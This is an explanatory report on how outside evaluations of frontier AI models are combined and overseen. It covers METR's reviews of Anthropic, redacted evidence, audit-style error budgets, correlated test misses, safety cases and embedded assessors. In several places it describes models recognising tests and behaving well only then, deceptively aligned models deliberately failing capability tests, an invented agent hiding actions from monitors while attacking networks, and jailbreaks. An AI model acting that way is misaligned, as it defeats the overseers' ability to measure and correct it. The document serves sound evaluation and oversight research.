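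Anthropic had itself raised its rating of this risk in the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in hacking tests but thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". The report also includes a review by Mythos 5, which had access to Anthropic's internal messages, documents and code. Mythos 5 could consult more material than Jurkovic and colleagues could, but it was reviewing a report about the risks of Anthropic's models, including itself.

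Anthropic had the right to veto the METR review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review before publication. The right still matters because readers might never hear of a review that a developer vetoed.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR saw far more when it examined automated research. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic as embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with nearly the same access as an employee. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free in its analysis.

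This access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

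The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But a reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.2 or 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

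METR published its own estimate on the same day. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Its main measure, a combined benchmark score, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was unsure whether this meant that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

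Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

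METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so it also depended partly on Anthropic to supply accurate and complete data.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the deeper November assessment but nothing from the lightweight October review. This makes some sense, because an evaluator with deeper access sees more confidential information that it can't publish. Deeper access means the evaluator doesn't have to trust the developer as much, but readers may then have to trust the evaluator more.

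Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own judgements. Publication would also make it easier to identify evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the developer. She accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time make full transparency impossible. Anthropic's reason for its redactions is serious, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. A second evaluator with access to the redacted evidence could check METR's reasoning without making those methods public.

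### A graded rule for relying on others' work

The audit research and METR's reviews suggest five ways to handle someone else's result, listed from least to most work. The rule below is a proposal based on that evidence, not an established standard.

| Step | What the reviewer does | What it can catch | When to move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accept the summary | Checks its scope, model version, arithmetic and stated limits | Gaps and inconsistencies | The overall conclusion depends on the result, the result is close to a threshold, or something important is missing |
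| 2. Question the authors | Asks about exceptions, missing data and changes to the plan | Misunderstandings and undisclosed choices | The answers are vague or conflict with other evidence, or the authors benefit from the result |
| 3. Inspect records | Reads some logs at random and searches for known problems | Miscounting, cheating, broken tasks and skipped work | The records are incomplete, the authors chose which ones to show, or a fault could change the conclusion |
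| 4. Rerun a sample | Runs some of the same tests on the same model version and harness | Results that don't reproduce | The new results differ by more than chance, or the test itself may be weak |
| 5. Repeat the test | Builds a separate test of the same claim | A weak harness or badly chosen tasks | If the results still conflict, the reviewer narrows or withholds the conclusion |

If a release depends on one hacking test, the reviewer should plan from the start to inspect the test's records, because access may end before any doubts arise. A summary may be enough for a minor test whose results agree with those of several others.

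How many records a reviewer must inspect depends on how common the fault is. If a share *p* of the records contain it, the chance that *n* random records all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault in 5% of records, reading 59 gives the reviewer a 95% chance of finding at least one. The intrusions in Irregular's environments occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, so a reviewer would have needed to read at least 30,000 records for the same chance. Random sampling can find common faults, but reviewers need a targeted search to find rare and serious events.

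A targeted search can miss things too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search for intrusions, which relied on an AI agent, missed the fourth case. For its wider search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first looked for signs such as public internet addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that were flagged. This search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check. A reviewer could go further by planting invented cases among the records and counting how many the search finds.

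Reruns also need enough attempts. Suppose an evaluator reports from a large test that a model succeeds 10% of the time, and a reviewer makes 30 new attempts. Five successes would be weak evidence against the reported rate, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would get five or more about 18% of the time. Nine would be a good reason to move to the last step, because such a model would get nine or more only about 0.2% of the time.

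If a step is impossible because the records are secret or the developer has withdrawn the model, the reviewer should try a higher step or limit the conclusion rather than go back to accepting the summary. METR did something like this with the February report. It found the survey inadequate, but its own tests of Opus 4.6 gave it separate grounds for agreeing with Anthropic.

Outsiders can't inspect the redacted evidence behind METR's November estimate, so they would need other evidence too. They could measure how quickly Anthropic's public models improve on public benchmarks, but they would learn little about unreleased models or how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research.

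## Combining separate results into one judgement of risk

A reviewer who has checked every evaluator's work still has to decide what the results mean together. Each test leaves some chance of error, and these chances accumulate. Auditors plan for this before they start by setting a limit on error for each part of a group, called component materiality.

### How auditors set a limit for each part

Aggregation risk is the danger that tolerable errors add up to an intolerable total. According to the FRC, it generally grows with the number of parts that auditors test separately. The FRC's standard leaves the component limits that contain this risk to professional judgement, without giving a formula. It suggests considering the subsidiary's size, the errors found in its earlier audits, and how widely the group's figures are spread across subsidiaries.

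Suppose a group can tolerate errors of $5 million and has five subsidiaries of equal size. A cautious lead auditor could allow $1 million for each, so that five missed errors at the limit would total $5 million. This is safe but expensive, because auditors must do more testing to find smaller errors, even though they are unlikely to miss one in all five subsidiaries at once. A careless lead auditor could allow nearly $5 million for each. If each subsidiary has an independent 5% chance of containing a missed error that large, the chance that at least one does is about 23%.

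Steven Glover and three co-authors propose a middle course in the Journal of Accountancy's *Component Materiality for Group Audits* (2008). They calculate how many subsidiaries with missed errors a lead auditor should allow for. In this example, the chance that two or more have one is 2.3%, slightly above the 2% they accept for the group. The chance that three or more do is 0.12%, so the lead auditor should allow for two. Dividing five subsidiaries by two gives a multiple of 2.5. Multiplying this by $5 million gives a ceiling of $12.5 million for all five limits together, or $2.5 million each, so two missed errors of that size would total $5 million.

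The ceiling can exceed the group's limit because it only guides planning. When the results arrive, the lead auditor adds up the known and projected errors from every subsidiary and compares the total with the original $5 million limit.

Subsidiaries are seldom equal in size, so the lead auditor also needs a way to divide the ceiling among them. In another of Glover's examples, the group's limit is $1 million, the ceiling is $2.5 million, and the five subsidiaries have revenues from $20 million to $60 million. Dividing the ceiling in proportion to revenue gives the smallest subsidiary a limit of $250,000 and the largest $750,000. Using the square root of revenue instead gives them about $360,000 and $623,000, which shifts some testing from the smallest subsidiary to the largest. The lead auditor then adjusts these figures for risk and keeps every limit below the group's.

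Glover and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for errors with a common cause, such as faulty accounting software in all five subsidiaries. It also leaves out small errors that fall within each subsidiary's limit but add up to a large one. They expect good group-wide controls and communication between audit teams to reduce both dangers.

Stewart and Kinney (2013), in *Group Audits, Group-Level Controls, and Component Materiality*, argue that the methods auditors use in practice vary widely, lack theoretical support, and may fall short of the desired assurance or cost too much. Their model uses what the lead auditor already knows about the group's structure and controls to find the most efficient set of limits that reaches that assurance. Their results suggest that group-wide controls are central to an efficient audit. Graham, Bedard and Dutta (2018), in *Managing Group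 Audit Risk in a Multicomponent Audit Setting*, address how many subsidiaries to test when testing a few large ones isn't enough. Their method requires auditors to write down the assumptions behind the choice, so a reviewer can at least challenge them.

### Judging size and other risks separately

Before setting limits, a lead auditor has to decide which subsidiaries matter most. Size is easy to measure and tends to dominate the decision, even when a smaller subsidiary has risks such as inexperienced managers or unusual contracts.

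Ann Backof and three colleagues tested a remedy on 88 auditors, nearly all partners or managers (*The benefits of a 'decomposed' approach to group audit planning*, Journal of Accountancy, 2019). The auditors planned the audit of a group with seven components, two of them large enough to matter for their size alone. Some auditors made a single judgement from all the evidence together. Others judged size and the remaining risks separately and wrote down each judgement before making a plan.

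Both groups of auditors planned the same total effort, but those who made separate judgements directed more of it to components with serious risks unrelated to size. The others put more effort into small components that posed less risk, perhaps to reach a target percentage of the corporate group's business. *Can combining judgment decomposition and notetaking improve group auditors' sensitivity* (Backof, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the study, confirms that making separate judgements did not lead auditors to neglect size.

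The researchers had built the important risks into the case and counted attention to those risks as quality, so the experiment doesn't show that the plans would have caught more errors. But the remedy takes little effort, and AI evaluators may be similarly tempted to focus on whatever has a number. A biology score just below a danger threshold can draw attention away from a change that has no score, such as the developer giving the model permission to work unsupervised for days. A lead evaluator could rate the test scores first, rate such changes separately, and write down both ratings before deciding where to test hardest.

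### Why AI tests have no component materiality

AI test results have no common unit, so a lead evaluator can't divide up a total limit on error as a lead auditor can. The nearest substitute is to divide up the chance that a test misses a real problem. A lead evaluator willing to accept a 5% chance of missing something might allow 0.5% each for biology and hacking and 4% for everything else. But this method ignores severity, so overlooking an ability to design a pathogen that could kill thousands of people would count the same as overlooking a tendency to flatter users.

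Weighting each miss by its severity creates another difficulty. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, so no limit on error would be low enough. British safety regulation avoids this by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an organisation stop when the burden of reducing risk further would grossly outweigh the benefit. This rule is workable for a developer, but it doesn't specify how much error a lead evaluator should allow in each test.

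The miss rates are also unknown. Researchers could estimate a test's miss rate by planting known problems in models and counting how many the test finds. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of problems, the test would have to catch 299 planted problems out of 299. Creating that many distinct and realistic examples of a dangerous biological ability would be very hard, and dangerous in itself. The calculations below therefore use invented miss rates. They illustrate how errors combine and are not estimates for any real model.

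### Five tests of five different risks

Suppose a model has a real problem in each of five risk areas, and each area's test misses 5% of problems. The chance that all five tests succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 23%. To hold that chance to 5%, each test could miss only about 1% of problems. A test that seems reliable enough on its own may therefore not be reliable enough when it is one of five.

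Most models will not have a problem in every area. Suppose each area has a 10% chance of a problem before testing, and the tests never give false alarms. Out of 1,000 such areas, 100 would have a problem, and the test would miss 5 of them. It would clear all 900 areas without one. A clear result would therefore be wrong in 5 cases out of 905, or about 0.55%. With clear results in all five areas, the chance that some problem remains is 1 − 0.9945⁵, or about 2.7%, down from 41% before the tests.

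The 23% is the chance that at least one of the five tests misses a problem when every area has one. The 2.7% is the chance that something is wrong after five clear results, and it depends heavily on how likely people thought problems were before testing.

| Chance of a problem in each area before testing | Chance that some problem remains if each test misses 5% | Chance that some problem remains if each test misses 20% |
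|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 50% | 22% | 60% |

A developer and a critic could therefore accept the same five results and still disagree about the model. If the developer thinks problems are rare and the critic thinks they are as likely as not, the developer would put the remaining risk at 2.7% and the critic at 22%.

These calculations assume that a problem in one area doesn't make a problem in another more likely, and that a miss by one test doesn't make a miss by another more likely. Both assumptions are probably false for tests of a single model. This has only a limited effect on the chance of at least one miss. If the model has a problem in all five areas, that chance can't exceed 25%, the sum of the five tests' 5% chances, however the misses are related. It would fall to 5% if the tests always failed together.

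But failures are worse when tests fail together, because an evaluator who misses only one of five problems still has four warnings that something is wrong with the model. In the example with a 10% chance of a problem in each area, suppose a single fault blinds every test 5% of the time and the tests otherwise catch everything. Five clear results would then leave a 3.4% chance of a remaining problem, compared with 2.7% if each test failed independently at the same rate. The total hardly changes, but if the fault has occurred, the tests have provided no information about any of the five areas.

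### Two tests of the same risk

Dependence does much more damage when a developer uses a second test to back up the first. Suppose two evaluators test a model for the same dangerous ability, and each misses 20% of such abilities. If their errors are independent, both miss the ability in 20% of 20% of cases, or 4%. If their errors are related, the chance that both miss it is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where *m* is the miss rate of each test and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that the tests always miss the same problems. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%.

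Suppose that when one evaluator misses a problem, the other has a 60% chance of missing it too, compared with 20% if their errors were independent. The second test then removes only half of the risk that a developer who assumed independence would expect it to remove. Two reports of no problems would look the same whether or not the errors were independent.

Evaluators of a single model have several reasons to miss the same things, though nobody has measured how strongly their errors are correlated:

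- **The same harness.** A harness that loses earlier work during long tasks would hide the same abilities from every evaluator who uses it, whatever questions they ask.
- **The same developer guidance.** Evaluators with different harnesses could still all set the model's reasoning effort too low if they followed the same poor advice.
- **Evaluation awareness.** A model that recognises tests could behave well for every evaluator. If it recognises them by some common feature, such as fictional company names, tests by unconnected organisations could fail for the same reason.

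The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, similarly warns that watching a process may change how people carry it out. It also states that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. In AI evaluations, if a shared harness hides 10% of dangerous abilities, ten evaluators using it will still miss at least that 10%.

Researchers could plant known problems to help measure how often each test misses a problem and how correlated the tests' misses are. If two tests each missed 20 of 100 planted problems, and 12 of those were the same, the correlation would be 0.5. If their errors were independent, they would share about 4 misses. Until someone measures this, a developer adding one more test will often gain more from a different harness and a different kind of evidence than from another team with the same set-up. A slightly less accurate test can still be the better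 second test if it fails for different reasons.

### Gaps that no calculation repairs

The lead evaluator can include an untested risk in the calculation only if someone has listed it. In the example with a 10% chance of a problem in each of five areas, the remaining risk is 2.7% if all five are tested with clear results, and 12% if one is left untested. If nobody had thought of the fifth area, the lead evaluator would calculate the risk from the other four and get 2.2%, which looks better than the result of testing all five.

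A coverage table can expose such gaps before anyone calculates anything. The one below is for an invented AI agent, released as version 3.

| Risk | Tester | Version | Result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping someone make a biological weapon | Evaluator A | 3 | Below the danger threshold | Nothing within the agreed scope |
| Attacking company networks | Evaluator B | 2 | Attacks succeeded, but monitors caught them all | Version 3 has a better memory for long tasks, and nobody has repeated the test |
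| Hiding actions from monitors | Evaluator C | 3 | Often succeeded, but only in harmless office tasks | Whether the model can do this during an attack |
| Attacking a network while hiding from monitors | Nobody | None | None | Everything: B and C each tested one of the two abilities |
| Theft of the model by outsiders | Nobody | None | None | Everything: each evaluator thought the developer's security team had covered it |

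B and C could each write a reassuring report, B because monitors could see the attacks it found, and C because the hidden actions it found did no harm. But C's result suggests that the model might be able to hide its attacks, and B's suggests that its hidden actions might be harmful. The developer might therefore release a model that can attack networks without anyone noticing. Multiplying the two tests' miss rates wouldn't reveal this risk, because neither team missed anything it was looking for.

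The lead evaluator has to write the list of risks before filling in who tested what, because starting from the evaluators' reports would produce only the first three rows. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists four broad categories to start from: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It warns against judging a company's overall risk from isolated tests of its models, because the hardware and the company's decisions also contribute to the risk.

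Combinations are harder to list because their number grows quickly. Five abilities form 10 pairs, and ten abilities form 45. No developer could test them all thoroughly, so the lead evaluator needs to choose those that someone could plausibly use to cause harm. An attacker who wants to stay inside a company's network for months would clearly benefit from a model that can hide its actions. Few attackers would gain much from combining biological knowledge with skill at flattery, although it might be worth testing whether a model could persuade a laboratory to ignore its safety checks.

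The problem shown in the version column also occurs in accounting. If a subsidiary's financial year ends in September and the group's ends in December, the FRC requires the lead auditor to evaluate whether the group has adjusted the subsidiary's figures properly. An evaluator can't adjust a test result in this way for three months of model development. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. Under that rule, B's finding would have lapsed when the developer improved the model's memory.

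A coverage table doesn't show whether the tests were good, so a full one could be falsely reassuring. Whoever is responsible for the overall conclusion must still judge each result and fill the gaps.

### Findings that conflict

Suppose one evaluator reports that a model can take over a company network and another reports that it can't. When auditors find inconsistent evidence from different sources, the PCAOB requires them to do whatever further work is necessary to resolve the matter, then consider its effect on the rest of the audit. They can't simply average the results or choose whichever comes from the more respected organisation.

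International guidance reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* says a conflict between pieces of evidence may show that one of them is unreliable. It also refers to a specific duty to document information inconsistent with the auditor's final conclusion on a significant matter. A later reviewer can then see what the auditor knew and why it didn't change the opinion.

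A calculation shows how much a lead evaluator can lose by choosing the reassuring result. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 10% chance that the model has the ability. Each test misses the ability 20% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent, and the tests' errors are independent.

| Evidence the reader uses | Chance that the model has the ability |
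|---|---|
| Neither result | 10% |
| Only the reassuring result | 2% |
| Only the alarming result | 64% |
| Both results | 27% |

When one test finds a dangerous ability and another doesn't, the reader should be more worried than before the tests, because misses are more common than false alarms. If false alarms never happened, a single positive result would prove that the model has the ability, however many other tests failed to find it.

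The best next step is therefore to check whether the alarm was false. If the records show that the model took over the practice network without cheating, the lead evaluator can conclude that it has the ability, at least with the set-up and budget used in that test. The other evaluator's failures may still help estimate how often an attacker would succeed. Similarly, one confirmed jailbreak disproves a claim that nothing can get through a model's safeguards. OpenAI's own attackers found jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra that outside companies did not, and averaging the two results would not have described the safeguards.

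Conflicting alignment results need different treatment because both can be correct. If a model misbehaves in 12% of runs under vague rules and 0.4% under explicit ones, the average of about 6% would match the overall rate only if users gave vague and explicit rules equally often. A lead evaluator should report both rates with the conditions that produced them, then ask which conditions the model will be used under after release. If nobody knows, the higher rate is the safer basis for a decision about severe harm.

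Resolving a conflict may also affect results that nobody had questioned. The FRC notes that errors in several subsidiaries may point to a weakness throughout the group. If one evaluator finds that a fault in the developer's harness caused its low score, every other low score from that harness needs rechecking, including those in different risk areas.

Sometimes the model is due for release before anyone can explain the disagreement. The lead evaluator can then publish both findings, state what further work would resolve the disagreement, and decline to conclude that the model lacks the ability. The developer could still release the model with safeguards designed for one that has the ability, but its argument for release would depend on those safeguards.

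### Safety cases

A safety case uses evidence to argue that the risks of using a system for a particular purpose are acceptable. British industry has used safety cases formally since the 1960s, beginning with nuclear power. An author breaks an overall claim into narrower claims and links each to evidence. An evaluator's result then supports a specific claim, so a reader can see which conclusions would fail if the result were wrong.

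Feakins and colleagues, safety and law researchers at the University of York, sketch a case for the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under this claim, the case addresses two hazards. The model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it could be deceptively aligned, behaving well during training and testing while pursuing different goals. For each hazard, the case sets out controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, with evidence for each.

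Putting both hazards under one claim makes it easier to examine how they affect each other. A deceptively aligned model might deliberately fail the weapons tests, so doubts about its alignment also weaken the evidence that it lacks dangerous knowledge. The case would need to link the two arguments explicitly, because otherwise a reader could accept the weapons results without noticing that they depend on the model's honesty.

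For the same reason, Feakins and colleagues object to proposals that would divide a safety case into separate parts, such as one for the first stage of training. They argue this would obscure how decisions at different stages interact. A separate safety case from each evaluator would have the same weakness. Feakins and colleagues also recommend a hazard log, which tracks each hazard and the action taken on it, and a named risk owner who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Their sketch is basic and illustrative, using evidence from published research, and they have not tested it on a real release.

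A clearly structured argument can still be weak. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of a safety case about misuse for hacking, the claim that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim depended on seven elements all holding, so 95% confidence in it required about 99.3% confidence in each element. With lower example figures, including 60%, 80% and 90% for the three pieces of evidence, confidence in the claim fell to about 20%.

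They reached the 20% by multiplying together the confidence in each element, which assumes that the elements are independent. They also used a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each element and subtracts the total from 100% to get a lower limit on confidence. Here the doubts came to more than 100%, so the lower limit was zero. Barrett, Fox and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but the cautious method's lower limit is valid without it. That method therefore suits a lead evaluator who suspects that several results share a cause but can't tell how strongly they are linked.

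They expect a full safety case to be harder still, though they suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. The arguments help less if they tend to fail together, as with two tests of one risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a "barrier argument", in which human review catches what an automated filter lets through. If people review only the conversations that the filter flags, they will never see what it missed, and the case will wrongly count human review as a second safeguard.

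Barrett, Fox and colleagues also describe a way to handle doubts without averaging them. A doubt that could undermine part of the argument is called a defeater. If nobody can confirm or refute it, the affected claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the conclusion that the system is safe. An unexplained conflict between two evaluators could be a defeater. The developer would have to resolve the conflict, change the argument so it no longer relied on the disputed claim, or accept that the case was incomplete.

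Feakins and colleagues discuss a criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence because writing safety cases has bad effects on how they think. A team trying to argue that its model is safe may well look harder for support than for objections. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development, but acknowledge that a bad one can become "paper safety", a document used merely to approve a decision already made.

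Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend that people outside the company try to find flaws in the case. Their checklist includes whether the assumptions in separate safety cases are compatible. A challenger reviewing the invented agent in the coverage table would notice that B's reassurance depends on monitors that C had shown the model could often evade.

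## Arrangements for keeping divided evaluations coherent

A challenger can notice that one evaluator's finding undermines another's only if it can see both. At present, the developer is usually the only party that holds all the results, and it decides who else may see them. Other arrangements would give this role to an outside organisation or divide it among several. The table compares five arrangements, which can overlap.

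| Arrangement | Who plans | Who sees everything | Who can publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer as coordinator | Developer | Developer | Developer; evaluators often need its approval | Developer, though some evaluators decline payment |
| Lead evaluator with subcontractors | Lead evaluator | Lead evaluator, as far as its access goes | Lead evaluator, perhaps with redactions | Usually the developer |
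| Consortium | The members together | Nobody, unless members pool their records | The members | The members or a common fund |
| Embedded assessors | Assessor and developer agree the scope | Developer | Assessor, after the developer's redactions | The developer, donors or both |
| Government body | Government body | Government body, if it can obtain access | Government body, within secrecy rules | Taxpayers |

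### The developer as coordinator

A developer can coordinate quickly because it knows which version each evaluator tested and needs nobody's permission to compare results. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), developers' own teams typically assess risk in two stages, first measuring what the model can do and then checking the safeguards. External evaluators may confirm a result, test a claim by an independent method or supply missing expertise.

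The weakness of having the developer coordinate is that it also controls what the outside evaluators can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. This arrangement also has no equivalent of the lead auditor in a group audit, who is independent of the company and can refuse a favourable opinion.

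The arrangement does better at building familiarity between evaluators and developers. METR and Apollo evaluate successive models from the same developers, and Downey and Bedard's study of group audits associated experienced component teams with fewer coordination problems. A new coordinator would benefit from keeping these working relationships.

### A lead evaluator with subcontractors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, sets out the fullest proposal for an outside lead. Where one organisation lacks the necessary range of expertise, a lead auditor would bring in subcontractors with different skills and combine their evidence on the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Auditors would choose their own measures and could change the scope when they found a problem. Their report would give the scope, the conclusions and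 the reasoning in a standard form.

The main argument for having a lead is that an audit can be right about one part of a company and still mislead readers about the whole. Brundage and his co-authors call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

- Auditors examine the main public model and miss a riskier internal one with wider permissions.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit.
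- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe when the company combines them.
- Auditors find the public product secure, but thieves can reach the model's weights through the training systems and then run it without safeguards.

A subcontractor could do its own part correctly in all four cases, so someone with a view of the whole company would have to notice the problem.

The proposal also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

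| Level | Length | What auditors can see and do | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test several versions of one system, read some private information about it and interview key staff | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Read samples of logs and incident records, interview staff in several departments, and repeat some of the company's own tests | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
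| AAL-3, high | Several years for the lead, with many subcontractors | Inspect the models' internal computations and examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Understand all the company's systems, hardware and governance well enough to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

The paper recommends that every frontier developer start with AAL-1 and that the leading ones aim to reach AAL-2 soon. Audits at these levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. At AAL-2, auditors would also use statistical signatures to check that the model they examined is the one the company deployed. In financial auditing, a lead auditor has a similar duty to confirm that the figures a component auditor examined are the ones in the group's accounts.

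A lead evaluator could answer for the conclusion only if each specialist's contract repeated the lead's terms on access, conflicts of interest and record-keeping, and required the specialist to report errors it found later. Otherwise, the developer might promise the lead access to all test logs while a separate agreement forbids the biology specialist from showing its logs to anyone else. The lead would then have to accept a summary.

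The lead could also put its name to work done mostly by a subcontractor. A large consultancy might sign a report on biological risk that a small laboratory had written, although nobody at the consultancy knew enough virology to judge the test questions. The SEC has described lead auditors who did much the same. Disclosing each firm's share of the hours would expose the most extreme cases. A stronger safeguard would be to require the lead to employ someone who can challenge the subcontractor's work, and to rerun part of the subcontractor's test.

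The audit evidence gives some support for using a lead evaluator in large assessments. Scripted work was associated with less trouble in complex groups and more in simple ones, so a detailed central plan probably suits a model with nine outside testers better than one with two. Engaging the specialists for several years would also give them time to learn the developer's systems.

Staff of METR, Apollo and the non-profit research lab Transluce helped write the proposal, and all three organizations could gain work from it. The listed authors do not necessarily agree with every claim. Nobody can yet carry out the levels that would give a lead auditor the most authority.

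### A consortium

In a consortium, evaluators make some decisions together and none of them leads. The largest example is a network of governments, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, the UK, Kenya and the European Union, and describes a new focus on the science of evaluation.

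A network like this is well placed to agree on definitions, and its joint exercises uncovered faults that one institute might have missed. But no member is responsible for a conclusion about a particular model, whereas both firms in a joint audit are responsible for the opinion they issue.

Evaluators outside government can also agree on the conditions they work under. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab undertakes to document its conditions at OpenAI using that standard. Three of them bear directly on how far readers can trust the result:

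- On independence, Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- On payment, Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI, which does cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace.
- On choice of methods, Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

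Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If all evaluators reported the conditions they worked under in the same form, readers could see when two findings differed because one developer had been less open than another. Disclosure alone would not improve bad conditions, though it might embarrass a developer that imposed them.

A consortium could also change who pays. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and supply the first capital. Pooled funding would make it harder for one developer to punish an unwelcome finding by ending a contract. But the Forum's members are developers, so the fund would need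 trustees who do not answer to them. Otherwise, evaluators would depend on the whole industry instead of one company.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that embedded assessors are needed because tests of a nearly finished model come too late. A misaligned model could do harm earlier, while the developer is using it internally. Apollo points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose well before a final version existed. The paper adds that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't observe by questioning a model.

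Anthropic and OpenAI both began such programmes in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said the aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and Anthropic also lists expertise as a requirement.

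EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives more of the terms. The six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it also decides whether a passage falls into one of them. These terms improve on the earlier ones for Jurkovic and colleagues' review, under which Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

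On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table shows how their tasks and conditions differ.

| Assessor | Task | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
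| Goodfire | Examining models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour; later, perhaps, a test of its monitors | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |

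The evaluators' tasks depend on each other. Apollo will assess, among other claims, the claim that strong evaluations do not elicit attempts at subversion. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's evaluations detect deception poorly, any results Apollo takes from them will be weaker evidence. Apollo can run its own tests, but reading Transluce's findings before finishing its report would still help. The four evaluators would benefit from a written right to see each other's drafts, including the parts that OpenAI redacts for the public.

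OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee may be the best place to bring the findings together. It will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report and can hear disputes about access. If it received all four reports in full, it could compare them, though it would need expert help and is part of the organisation being assessed.

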